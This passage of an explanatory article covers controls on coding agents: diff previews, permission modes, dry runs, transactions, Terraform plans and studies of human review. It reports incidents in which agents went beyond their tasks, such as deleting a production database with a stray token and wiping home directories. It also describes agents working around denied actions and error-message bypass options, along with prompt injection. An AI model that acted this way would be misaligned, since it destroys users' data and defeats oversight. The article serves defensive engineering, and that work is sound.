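# Engineering controls for coding agents: previews, separate working copies, protected secrets, logs and rollback

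## What coding agents can change, and how one deleted a production database

Coding agents are AI programs that do software work on a developer's behalf. Each consists of a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services repeatedly until it finishes a task. Well-known examples are Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Older coding assistants only suggested text for the developer to paste in. An agent acts directly on the machine with most of the developer's own access, so its mistakes can affect anything it is able to change.

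Engineering controls are technical measures that limit what those mistakes can destroy: previews of changes, separate working copies, protected secrets, logs and prepared ways to undo changes. Programmers developed most of them before coding agents existed, to guard against their own mistakes and faulty scripts, and now use them to guard against agents' mistakes too.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. To act, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, such as "run this command" or "replace this line in this file". The program around the model, called the harness, checks the request against the current permissions, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

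Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of fixing failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. In the second, the model requests two files and receives their contents. In the third, it requests an edit and another test run, which passes. In the fourth, it reports the fix in plain text. Larger tasks chain dozens of tool calls this way, and no human has to act between turns unless a permission check pauses the loop.

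The loop continues after the harness denies a tool call. The model receives the rejection as the result of that call and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. Error messages also become input, and the next tool call is often an attempt to get around the error. This persistence makes agents useful for debugging, but it also explains how a small obstacle can lead to a large action that nobody requested.

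### What an agent can reach

By default, the harness runs as an ordinary program under the developer's user account, and the operating system gives it the same access as that account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, in an edition that mentions version 2.1.283, lists the project's files, its Git state and the terminal as things Claude can access. It describes terminal access this way: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

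A coding agent that runs with a developer's permissions can reach beyond the project folder to the rest of the home directory, which holds other projects, private keys and the saved logins of command-line tools. It can also read environment variables, the named values that a program inherits when another program starts it, which often contain database passwords and API keys. It can use the network, and it can reach cloud accounts because a developer's machine usually stores tokens for the company's hosting provider. Any command that uses such a token acts on remote servers with the developer's authority.

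By default, harnesses restrict writing more than reading. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness asks before file edits and most shell commands. It generally doesn't ask before running a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder, print a file or search for a phrase, though a separate setting can tighten this for paths outside the project. Reading can still do harm, because a password or token gives access to whoever has read it. Anthropic also warns in its permissions documentation that restricting the agent's dedicated web tool does not block network access, since an agent with shell access can still reach any address.

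### Git in brief

Several of the controls depend on Git, the version-control program that most software projects use to record their history. A Git repository is a project folder together with a hidden database of its past states. A commit is one recorded state, stored with a date, an author, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. A branch is a movable name for the latest commit in a line of work. Branches let two people develop different features from the same starting point without overwriting each other's work. Most teams keep a copy of the repository on a server and "push" new commits to it. A force push replaces the server's version of a branch even if that discards commits.

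The working tree is the set of project files as they stand on disk now, including edits that nobody has committed. Git sorts these files into kinds, and the sorting decides what it can bring back:

- Tracked files are those Git already knows about, because they are in the latest commit or a developer has marked them for the next one.
- Untracked files sit in the folder, but nobody has added them to Git.
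- Ignored files are untracked files that match a list of patterns the developer has told Git to pass over. Build output usually belongs here, and so do local settings files with passwords in them.

If an agent deletes every file in the working tree but leaves Git's hidden database alone, Git can restore each tracked file to its last committed version. An afternoon of uncommitted edits is probably gone, and Git has no copy of the local settings file, because the developer rightly set Git to ignore it. Git protects even code only partially, and it doesn't protect a database on a server, which is where the best-known accident of 2026 happened.

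### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It hosted its database with Railway. Its developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which they ran with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X dated 25 April 2026.

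The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system on which PocketOS tried out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage that holds a service's data. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent needed an API token, a string that authorises requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and, he writes, did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API deleted the volume with no confirmation step, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

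The deletion also removed the backups. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

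The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to Crane's post and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events. Crane, writing on the Saturday, says it happened "yesterday afternoon" and places a Railway announcement of 23 April on the day before it. Accounts differ on the date, at least partly because of press reports. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), written for ABC News, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on Saturday.

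How much data was recovered is less certain. Crane's first post reported three months of records gone, and many retellings stop there, but on the Sunday he wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on Railway's blog the following Tuesday, describes the customer as "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says "apparently in full", while OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with AI-generated text, still lists "significant data loss". Crane and Railway agree that the data was recovered, but the claim that all of it was rests only on Railway's statement. The permanent loss was therefore probably small or nil, and the main harm was an outage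 of about 30 hours and a weekend of manual repair.

Both sides also told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when Crane and Railway's chief executive made direct contact. Crane had raised the alarm publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether recovery was possible.

Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree on two facts. Crane says that the backups sat in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite. Even so, a backup that a customer can neither see nor reach is little help when he is trying to reopen on Saturday morning. Crane also says that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, though he concedes that the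 token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

### Instructions and enforced restrictions

PocketOS had given its agent written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent's reply quoted an instruction never to guess and another against destructive Git commands, such as a force push, unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that. A model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, from the conversation so far, and the explanation may have no causal connection with the tool call. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* makes this point after going through the rules file and session log on screen with Crane, and recommends relying on real logs over the agent's own account. ServiceNow sells a product for governing agents, so it has a commercial interest in the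 story. The rules file is better evidence than the agent's reply. It contained the instructions, which did not prevent the deletion.

An instruction in a prompt is part of the model's input, so it makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but guarantees nothing. Long sessions can weaken it further, because Claude Code replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost. The rule against destructive operations was also worded narrowly, at least as the agent quoted it. It referred to Git commands, but the agent deleted a disk volume through a web API. A person would understand that the rule was meant to cover that too, but a model may not always apply it so broadly.

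A restriction can also be enforced outside the model, by ordinary program code that checks each tool call against a rule and refuses any that break it, whatever text the model has produced. Anthropic's documentation says permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while it describes the files that hold standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". After the deletion, Crane likewise wrote that system prompts "are advisory, not enforcing". An online commenter quoted by ServiceNow borrows terms from workplace safety, where a warning sign is an administrative control and a guard on a saw is an engineering control; in these terms, a prompt is an administrative control.

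Enforcement has gaps too. A check in the harness, the operating system or the remote service covers only the requests that pass through it. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. The checking code may also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. A Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, a setting meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

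Even so, a fault in enforcement is easier to deal with than a disregarded instruction. Rewording a prompt can't ensure that an agent will comply, but someone can reproduce an enforcement fault, correct it and be reasonably confident that the correction holds for every later request. Railway did roughly this within days by extending the 48-hour delay to its API.

### Three sources of harm and three jobs for the controls

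An agent can cause harm when it pursues the right goal but acts on a false belief. If the agent's later account is accurate, this partly explains the PocketOS deletion, because the agent guessed that it would affect only staging. An agent can also misread its instructions. Even with the facts right, it may do something the user did not want because its interpretation of the request, in Abdelwahab's phrase, "can drift". This also happened to some extent at PocketOS, where the agent treated a task in staging as permission to delete storage.

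The third source is prompt injection, in which an agent reads hostile text and treats it as instructions. This can happen because the developer's request, file contents, web pages and command output all accumulate in the same context window, the text from which the model produces its next output. A model may learn to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in this setup reliably stops it from following instructions in a downloaded file. An attacker therefore only needs to place text where the agent will read it, and does not need access to the developer's machine. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that researchers tricked a GitHub agent into leaking data from private repositories that summer.

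The source of harm affects how strong a control has to be. A simple rule will stop many errors and misreadings, because they tend to take the usual form of a command. Hostile text can be written to exploit gaps in the rule, so the rule shouldn't be relied on against an attacker. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, a rule that blocks a command by its wording covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

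Controls against all three sources can provide prevention, confinement or recovery. Prevention stops a bad action before it takes effect, for instance by showing a person the change first or by requiring a confirmation that the agent cannot supply itself. Confinement limits what a bad action can touch if it gets through, using a separate working copy, a sandbox or a token that works for only one purpose. Recovery repairs the damage afterward, using saved states, delayed deletion and backups stored away from the data. Logs help mainly with recovery, since nobody can undo an action without knowing that it happened.

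At PocketOS, prevention relied on written rules, and the stray token let the agent get past confinement. Recovery worked, but it came late and depended on copies that only the provider could reach. Restoring a backup cannot undo a leak once an agent has sent a private file or a password to a stranger, so protection against leaks depends almost entirely on prevention and confinement.

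## Reviewing file edits as diffs before they are written

An agent's mistake is easiest to stop before the harness carries out the agent's request. For file edits, the harness can show the developer the proposed changes and wait for approval before writing them. This preview is usually a diff, which lists the lines a change removes and adds.

### One edit, step by step

An edit begins as a tool call in which the model names a file, the text to replace and the new text. The harness reads the file, makes the replacement in memory, shows the developer the diff and waits for a decision. If the developer accepts the edit, the harness writes the new version to disk and reports success to the model. If the developer rejects it, the file stays unchanged and the loop continues.

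Suppose an agent is fixing a failing login test. It might propose this:

```diff
--- a/src/auth.ts
+++ b/src/auth.ts
@@ -41,7 +41,7 @@ function isExpired(session: Session) {
   const now = Date.now();
   const age = now - session.createdAt;
 
-  if (age > MAX_AGE) {
+  if (age > MAX_AGE && !session.remember) {
     return true;
   }
   return false;
```

The first two lines name the old and new versions of the file. The line with the @ signs shows that the excerpt starts at line 41 and covers seven lines in each version. A minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one, so a changed line appears twice. The other lines are unchanged and give context.

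Before this edit, every login session expired after a certain age. With the edit, a session never expires if its `remember` field is true. The harness computes the diff from the file itself, so the change is visible even if the model describes it as a small test fix. But the diff doesn't show where the value of `remember` comes from. The reviewer has to open other files to check whether a visitor's browser can set it, which would make the edit a security hole.

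### Before each edit, after a batch, or at the pull request

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees a diff of each edit and accepts or rejects it before it is written, according to the workshop guide *3.3 Code modes and extras*. Rejecting an edit leaves nothing to undo because the file has not changed. The drawback is that the user sees only one part of a larger change at a time. A change across ten files requires at least ten reviews, and it is hard to judge the first edit before the last one exists.

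The developer can instead let the agent finish, preferably in a separate working copy, and then review the whole change. By then the agent may have run the tests, and the developer can see how the edits fit together. But the edits are already on disk, so the developer has to use Git to reverse any that are wrong, and Git can't reverse the effects of code that ran in the meantime.

The last opportunity for review is the pull request, a proposal to merge a branch into the shared code. A hosting service such as GitHub displays it as a diff that people can comment on. A second person can read it, often after automated tests have run. Review at this point protects colleagues and customers, but it comes too late to protect the developer's machine, where the agent has been running commands throughout the task.

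### Planning and auto-accept modes

Product defaults have moved towards later review. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated approval as a research preview, it described a default under which the user had to approve every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, in an edition that mentions version 2.1.311, terminal and VS Code sessions have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283 unless the user or their organisation chose otherwise.

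In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code writes edits inside the working directory immediately, so most file edits skip this review. The classifier mainly reviews shell commands and network operations. A developer who wants to see each diff before it is written now has to switch to Manual mode.

A separate accept-edits mode also writes files in the working directory without asking. Anthropic suggests it for people who would rather review changes afterwards in their editor or with `git diff`. The mode also automatically approves a fixed set of file commands there, including `rm`, so an agent can delete files without a prompt, even files that were never committed.

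In Claude Code's plan mode, the user reviews a plan before the agent makes any edits. The agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, which the user can approve, rewrite or send back. On approval, the user chooses whether to check the edits one by one or leave them to auto mode. The agent can still run shell commands while it explores, so the mode is not strictly read-only. In terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions, Claude Code doesn't enforce the block on edits and only instructs the model not to make them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips*, engineers on the Claude Code team typically refine a plan and then switch to accepting edits automatically.

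Other products offer similar choices. Version 0.144.5 of OpenAI's Codex, from July 2026, had an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that both Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI distinguish between approving a single action and granting permission for the session or longer. Cognition AI's agent, Devin, asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

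### What a diff leaves out

A diff shows changes to a program's text, but not how the program behaves when it runs. Tests check that behavior only in the cases somebody thought to test.

A changed dependency is even harder to judge. Projects list the outside packages they use in a file, and changing one version number there can bring in thousands of lines of other people's code. The diff shows the reviewer one line removed and one added, but not the new code, which sits in a folder that Git normally ignores.

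The preview before each edit covers files that Git ignores, because the harness can compute it without Git. Pull requests normally leave these files out, and so does `git diff`, which also omits new files until somebody adds them to Git. A script that the agent runs can change any of these files without a preview. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

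Some files are also riskier to edit than they look because another program will later execute their contents. Git runs hook scripts at set moments such as a commit, for instance, and terminal start-up files and editor settings can also run commands. An edit to one of these files may run a command the next day with the developer's full access. Claude Code therefore keeps a list of protected paths that includes Git's own folder, common hook and editor folders, shell start-up files and the agent's own configuration. In auto mode, edits to these go to the classifier even if the user has written a rule allowing them. The bypass mode writes them without asking. No such list can be complete, because ordinary build and test files contain commands too.

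### How closely people read approval prompts

Previews only help if people read them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which users who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

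The 97% means little by itself, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve those too. A better test is how often people refuse requests they should refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

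This is the strongest measurement available, but Anthropic published it to justify a new default for its own product. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and developers may take more care with their own projects. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. The test also used commands, so it doesn't measure how well people read diffs.

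Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. That sample is very small, but the behaviour also appears in accident reports. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Because these cases come from reports of damage, they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

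### Finding faults in agent-written code

A careful reader can still miss a fault in a diff. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect that passed the study's automated checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Many checked the code, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. The study was small and its tasks were short, but the result is discouraging for diff review in particular, because reviewers are there to catch the faults that tests miss.

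People do better when they have to make the code work. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students used an AI assistant whose code sometimes contained a small deliberate bug, and 89.57% of their 2,636 sessions succeeded. Success doesn't necessarily mean the student detected a bug, and results from students solving set problems are poor evidence of how well professionals review a colleague's pull request.

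Reviewers may also become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers in open-source projects over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments attached to particular lines fell by 22% between each person's first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period.

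Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, but concede that they have no direct measure of code quality. Their evidence is weaker than it first appears because improving agents could produce the same pattern. Reviewers would rightly approve more of the agents' work and comment on it less, while approval of human work would have no reason to rise. A reviewer's accumulated experience did predict approval better than the calendar date did, which favours habituation, but the two rise together for any one reviewer and are hard to separate.

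Much agent-assisted code gets no recorded human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a human with AI had no outside review or comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests that received any review, 57.63% were reviewed only by agents and 8.08% only by humans. Some maintainers read changes without leaving a record, so people look at more of this code than these figures suggest.

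Whether AI wrote a pull request may affect human review less than how the contributor works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between human review rates for AI and other pull requests. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the human review rate was about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

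Reviewers do not treat every change alike. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of review over AI-generated code than over human-written code. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), projects merged 61.50% of agents' security-related pull requests, compared with 77.33% of agents' other pull requests. This is consistent with reviewers saving their effort for risky changes.

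### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed record of review under pressure comes from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year, using AI tools with no spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per person each month rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline.

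Review did not keep up as the company's pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less often substantive, which He and colleagues define as including a comment written by a person. The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at about half. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

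No sudden drop in quality followed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results don't show that the lost review was unnecessary, because the measures miss production incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The share of reversals can also fall while their number rises, if the total number of pull requests is growing.

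The study compares each developer with their own earlier output, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. This is good evidence that AI use raised output, although developers chose when to start. The more cautious estimate is 1.46 times, and the 2.09 figure also includes company-wide trends. The review figures have no such comparison. They come from one company with unusually generous tool budgets, and another company could have hired reviewers or slowed down.

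### Fewer prompts or better previews

One response to this evidence is that frequent prompts do harm by training people to approve without reading, and then to switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* blames prompts that are both excessive and uninformative, and Anthropic's tester study supports the concern about the number of prompts. The opposing argument is that a readable preview is still the easiest place to stop an error, since a rejected edit needs no repair. A preview can also catch problems that permission rules miss. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw agents do more than requested without breaking any permission rule, which is fairly easy to notice when an unrelated file appears in the diff.

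The two sides are partly talking about different prompts. Diffs and plans give the user the most information, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out, but most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line. The best evidence of careless approval concerns those commands. People reject plans far more often, perhaps because plans are easier to understand, because they arrive seldom and at a natural pause, or because they are wrong more often than single commands. The evidence is therefore clearer for cutting the number of prompts than for giving up previews.

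Prompts for routine edits are the obvious ones to drop, provided that the edits happen in a separate working copy and someone reads the whole diff before merging. The agent can still ask about files that run code later, changes to dependencies, and anything that Git can't restore. Permanent permissions should also be narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks*, the experimental system limited every "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, whereas the comparison system gave the tool unrestricted permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

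Automated screening can take over many of the remaining decisions. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no production use of screening that adapts to risk, but Claude Code's auto mode, a default since August, comes close. Its classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. AI reviewers of pull requests also miss problems. On a benchmark of real bugs in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before merging, but 64.2% of those that humans had found only after merging.

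Smaller diffs are easier to hold in mind, so it helps to ask the agent for one change at a time and to keep tidying-up separate from new behaviour. This doesn't help with faults that depend on code elsewhere, such as the one involving the `remember` field, which are also harder for AI reviewers to find. For those faults, a test that fails visibly is more useful than another reading, because participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues did much better when they could see a failure.

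Reviewers' time is scarce at the pull request stage. Yu et al. propose rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for review depth as well as output, and decide in advance which changes may merge without human review.

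## Previewing commands and infrastructure changes before they run

The harness can show a diff of a file edit before writing it, but it can't do the same for most shell commands. The developer sees the command's text, but its effect depends on how the shell interprets that text, which folder it runs in, and the current state of the machine and its remote services. A better preview shows the effect, such as the files a command would delete or the servers it would destroy.

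### What a command's text leaves out

Before a shell starts a program, it rewrites the command line, a step called expansion. It replaces `~` with the path of the home directory, `*` with a list of matching files, and a variable such as `$TARGET` with its value. Quotation marks determine which parts it rewrites. The program receives only the rewritten version, which the developer normally doesn't see.

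Reading a command before it runs can sometimes catch an error. In December 2025, a Claude Code user asked for a cleanup of packages in an old repository. According to Docker, which sells tools for isolating agents, the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are project folders, and the last is the user's entire home directory. Claude later pointed out the stray `~/` in the log (quoted in Willison 2025), but most of the files on the Mac were already gone.

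Other errors are much harder to see. *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes an agent that tried to delete one temporary folder on Windows by its full path. The deletion spread to the root of drive D, and the file system's journal recorded about 210,000 deletions in some 40 seconds. The user's own explanation, which is plausible, is that the terminal's current directory was inside the folder and the Windows command interpreter did not read a backslash before a closing quotation mark as the agent intended. The agent concluded that the cleanup had failed, although the error output listed folders from all over the drive. When another user reported a similar loss in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a reply apparently from Cursor's staff called the scenario "familiar".

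Even a command that everyone reads correctly can have an unexpected effect, because it may act on a different system from the one the developer has in mind. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, describes a case in which a request to change one field in a database schema ended with 87 tables dropped. The command would have been harmless on a test database, but a settings file pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check for that.

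### The Mythic Society deletion

The Mythic Society in Bengaluru, India, has documented ancient stone inscriptions, temples and coins since 2021. On 19 July 2026, Claude Code deleted a large part of the society's records during routine maintenance. Udaya Kumar P L, who directs the inscriptions project, reported the loss that night, and a GitHub issue describes it in detail. *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a second-hand account on the security blog The CyberSec Guru, draws on that issue and prints the command, but some of its explanations are doubtful.

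The agent wrote a command to empty an application's cache folders. The command found the folders and started a second shell for each one, passing the folder's path as `$1`. The second shell was supposed to delete everything inside `$1`. But the agent had put the second shell's instructions in double quotes, so the first shell replaced `$1` before the second one started. `$1` had no value in the first shell, which left an instruction to delete `/*`, meaning everything at the top of the file system.

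The same mistake is easy to reproduce safely with `echo`, which only prints what it receives:

```sh
sh -c "echo \"$1\"/*" demo /srv/cache   # prints the top-level folders of the system
sh -c 'echo "$1"/*' demo /srv/cache     # prints the contents of /srv/cache
```

The single quotes in the second line stop the first shell from expanding `$1`. A developer approving dozens of commands could easily miss the difference. On most Linux systems, the deletion program `rm` refuses to delete `/` without an extra option. That safeguard didn't help here because the shell had already expanded `/*` into a list of separate folders, none of which was `/`.

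The agent was working in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2, a Linux virtual machine that also shows the computer's Windows drives as folders, so the deletion also reached the Windows files. According to The CyberSec Guru, the society lost roughly 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites. The solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space, so recovery software found file names but no contents.

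The blog says that the command gained full administrator rights as it ran. The printed command doesn't support this, since it runs the deletion under `www-data`, the web server's restricted account, and deleting files gives a process no new powers. A simpler explanation for the Windows damage is that, by default, the Linux subsystem lets every Linux account write to the Windows drives, within the limits of the Windows user's permissions. This doesn't explain the blog's claim about lost Linux databases, because a different account normally owns those.

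The blog also reports that the agent noticed the problem and twice tried to stop the deletion, but Claude Code's safety classifier blocked both attempts. Udaya stopped the deletion after about four minutes by shutting down the whole Linux environment. If this is accurate, the harness approved a command and then blocked the agent from cancelling it. An agent should at least be able to stop a process it started.

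### Listing targets and dry runs

The simplest way to preview a deletion is to run the same selection with a harmless program in place of the destructive one, as in the `echo` test. For the cache cleanup, the harness or the developer would print the full path of every target, with a count and a total size, and delete nothing until someone had read the list. A reviewer who expects three cache folders but sees `/bin`, `/etc` and `/home` can reject the deletion without understanding shell quoting.

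The program should then delete the files on the saved list instead of evaluating the pattern again. Otherwise it may delete files the reviewer did not approve.

A list of the files a command will affect is also more precise than a description of its purpose. The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’* describes how Nick Davidov, an investor, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. A folder with 15 years of family photographs then disappeared, apparently because a renaming step went wrong. Apple keeps files for 30 days after they are removed from its cloud storage, so Davidov began downloading the photographs from there. He had approved the deletion of one category of files, but nothing restricted the agent's later commands to that category. A list would have protected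 the photographs only if the harness had also refused to remove anything that wasn't on it.

Many programs have a built-in dry run. `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that `git clean` would delete, and `rsync --dry-run` lists the files it would copy or remove when synchronising two folders. A dry run usually gives a much better preview than the command's text, because the program has received the expanded arguments and read the current state of the disk.

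A dry run's accuracy depends on how the program's developers implemented it. The preview may run different code from the real operation or skip steps that have side effects. `make -n`, which prints the commands a build would run, still executes certain marked lines. An agent's newly written script has no dry run unless someone asked for one.

A dry run is also of little use unless it is compulsory. Prisma's tools used to warn that a reset would lose all data. In unattended runs they blocked the command, but the error message named the option that would bypass the block. Prisma found that agents trying to finish a task tend to follow such advice, and the company says it has since hardened its tools. A separate check in the harness avoids this problem because the agent can't get past it by adding an option.

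### A transaction that reports 48,000 rows

A database can go further than a dry run by making a change provisionally. A transaction groups statements so that they all take effect when someone commits them, or none do if someone rolls them back. Until the commit, other users normally keep seeing the old data.

Suppose a customer is leaving, and a developer asks an agent to close that customer's trial and overdue accounts. The support ticket lists 12 of them, nine on trial and three overdue. The agent writes this:

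```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE accounts
SET status = 'closed'
WHERE customer_id = 311
  AND status = 'trial' OR status = 'overdue';
-- the database reports: UPDATE 48000
ROLLBACK;
```

SQL, the language of most databases, applies `AND` before `OR`, so the condition selects customer 311's nine trial accounts and every customer's overdue accounts. The database reports 48,000 changed rows, 47,991 of them overdue accounts. The developer expected 12 and rolls back the transaction, so no accounts are closed. With brackets around the two status conditions, the statement changes 12 rows, which the developer can check before committing.

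A script can make this comparison without a person by taking the expected number in advance and committing only if the database returns the same number. The expected number has to come from somewhere other than the statement being tested, such as the ticket, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it after seeing the result.

The developer should look at the 12 rows themselves, because the count can be right even when the rows are wrong. The count also leaves out rows that the database changes automatically in linked tables, so a statement that deletes one customer may report a single row but also remove thousands of orders. Some databases can't roll back certain operations. For example, MySQL commits immediately when a statement drops a table, whereas PostgreSQL can roll that back. A rollback also can't recall an email that a connected program has already sent.

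While a transaction stays open for review, it locks the rows it has changed, and other programs that need to update those rows must wait. A slow review could therefore stall the application. For large changes, it is usually better to test the statement on a copy of the data first and keep the transaction on the live system short.

### Terraform plans and the gap before execution

Terraform, a program from HashiCorp, sets up servers, networks and databases from a written description. The developer lists the resources that should exist, and Terraform compares that list with the cloud provider's current data and with a state file, where it records the real resources it manages. It then produces a plan, the closest equivalent of a diff for infrastructure, showing what it would create, change or destroy.

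A plan may be out of date by the time it runs. A colleague may have added a server, or an automatic process may have replaced one. File lists and dry runs can go out of date in the same way. Agents make this more likely because they keep working while a person reads the preview, and they may edit the script or settings file it depended on. A database transaction largely avoids this problem for the rows it has changed, because the commit keeps exactly the changes the database has already made.

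If a developer runs `terraform apply` on its own, Terraform makes a fresh plan, displays it and waits for approval. An option called auto-approve skips the wait. Someone who reviewed a plan an hour earlier and then uses that option has no assurance that Terraform will carry out the same plan. Saving the plan to a file narrows the gap:

```sh
terraform plan -out=review.tfplan    # work out the changes and save them
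terraform show review.tfplan         # read the saved plan
terraform apply review.tfplan        # carry out that plan
```

When `terraform apply` is given a saved plan file, it carries out the saved actions instead of working out new ones. It shows no approval prompt, since naming the file counts as approval. If the state file has changed since Terraform made the plan, Terraform rejects the plan, and the developer has to make a new one.

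This check covers only Terraform's state file, which doesn't change when someone edits a server by hand through the provider's website after the plan, so Terraform may miss the edit. Terraform may also fail partway through and leave the completed changes in place. The review offers no protection if the agent can replace the plan file after the developer reads it, so the approved copy should be stored where the agent can't write. That location should also be private, because a plan file can contain passwords in plain text.

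A plan also shows little about how valuable a resource is. An empty test database and one with years of customer records each appear as a single entry in the list of resources to destroy.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

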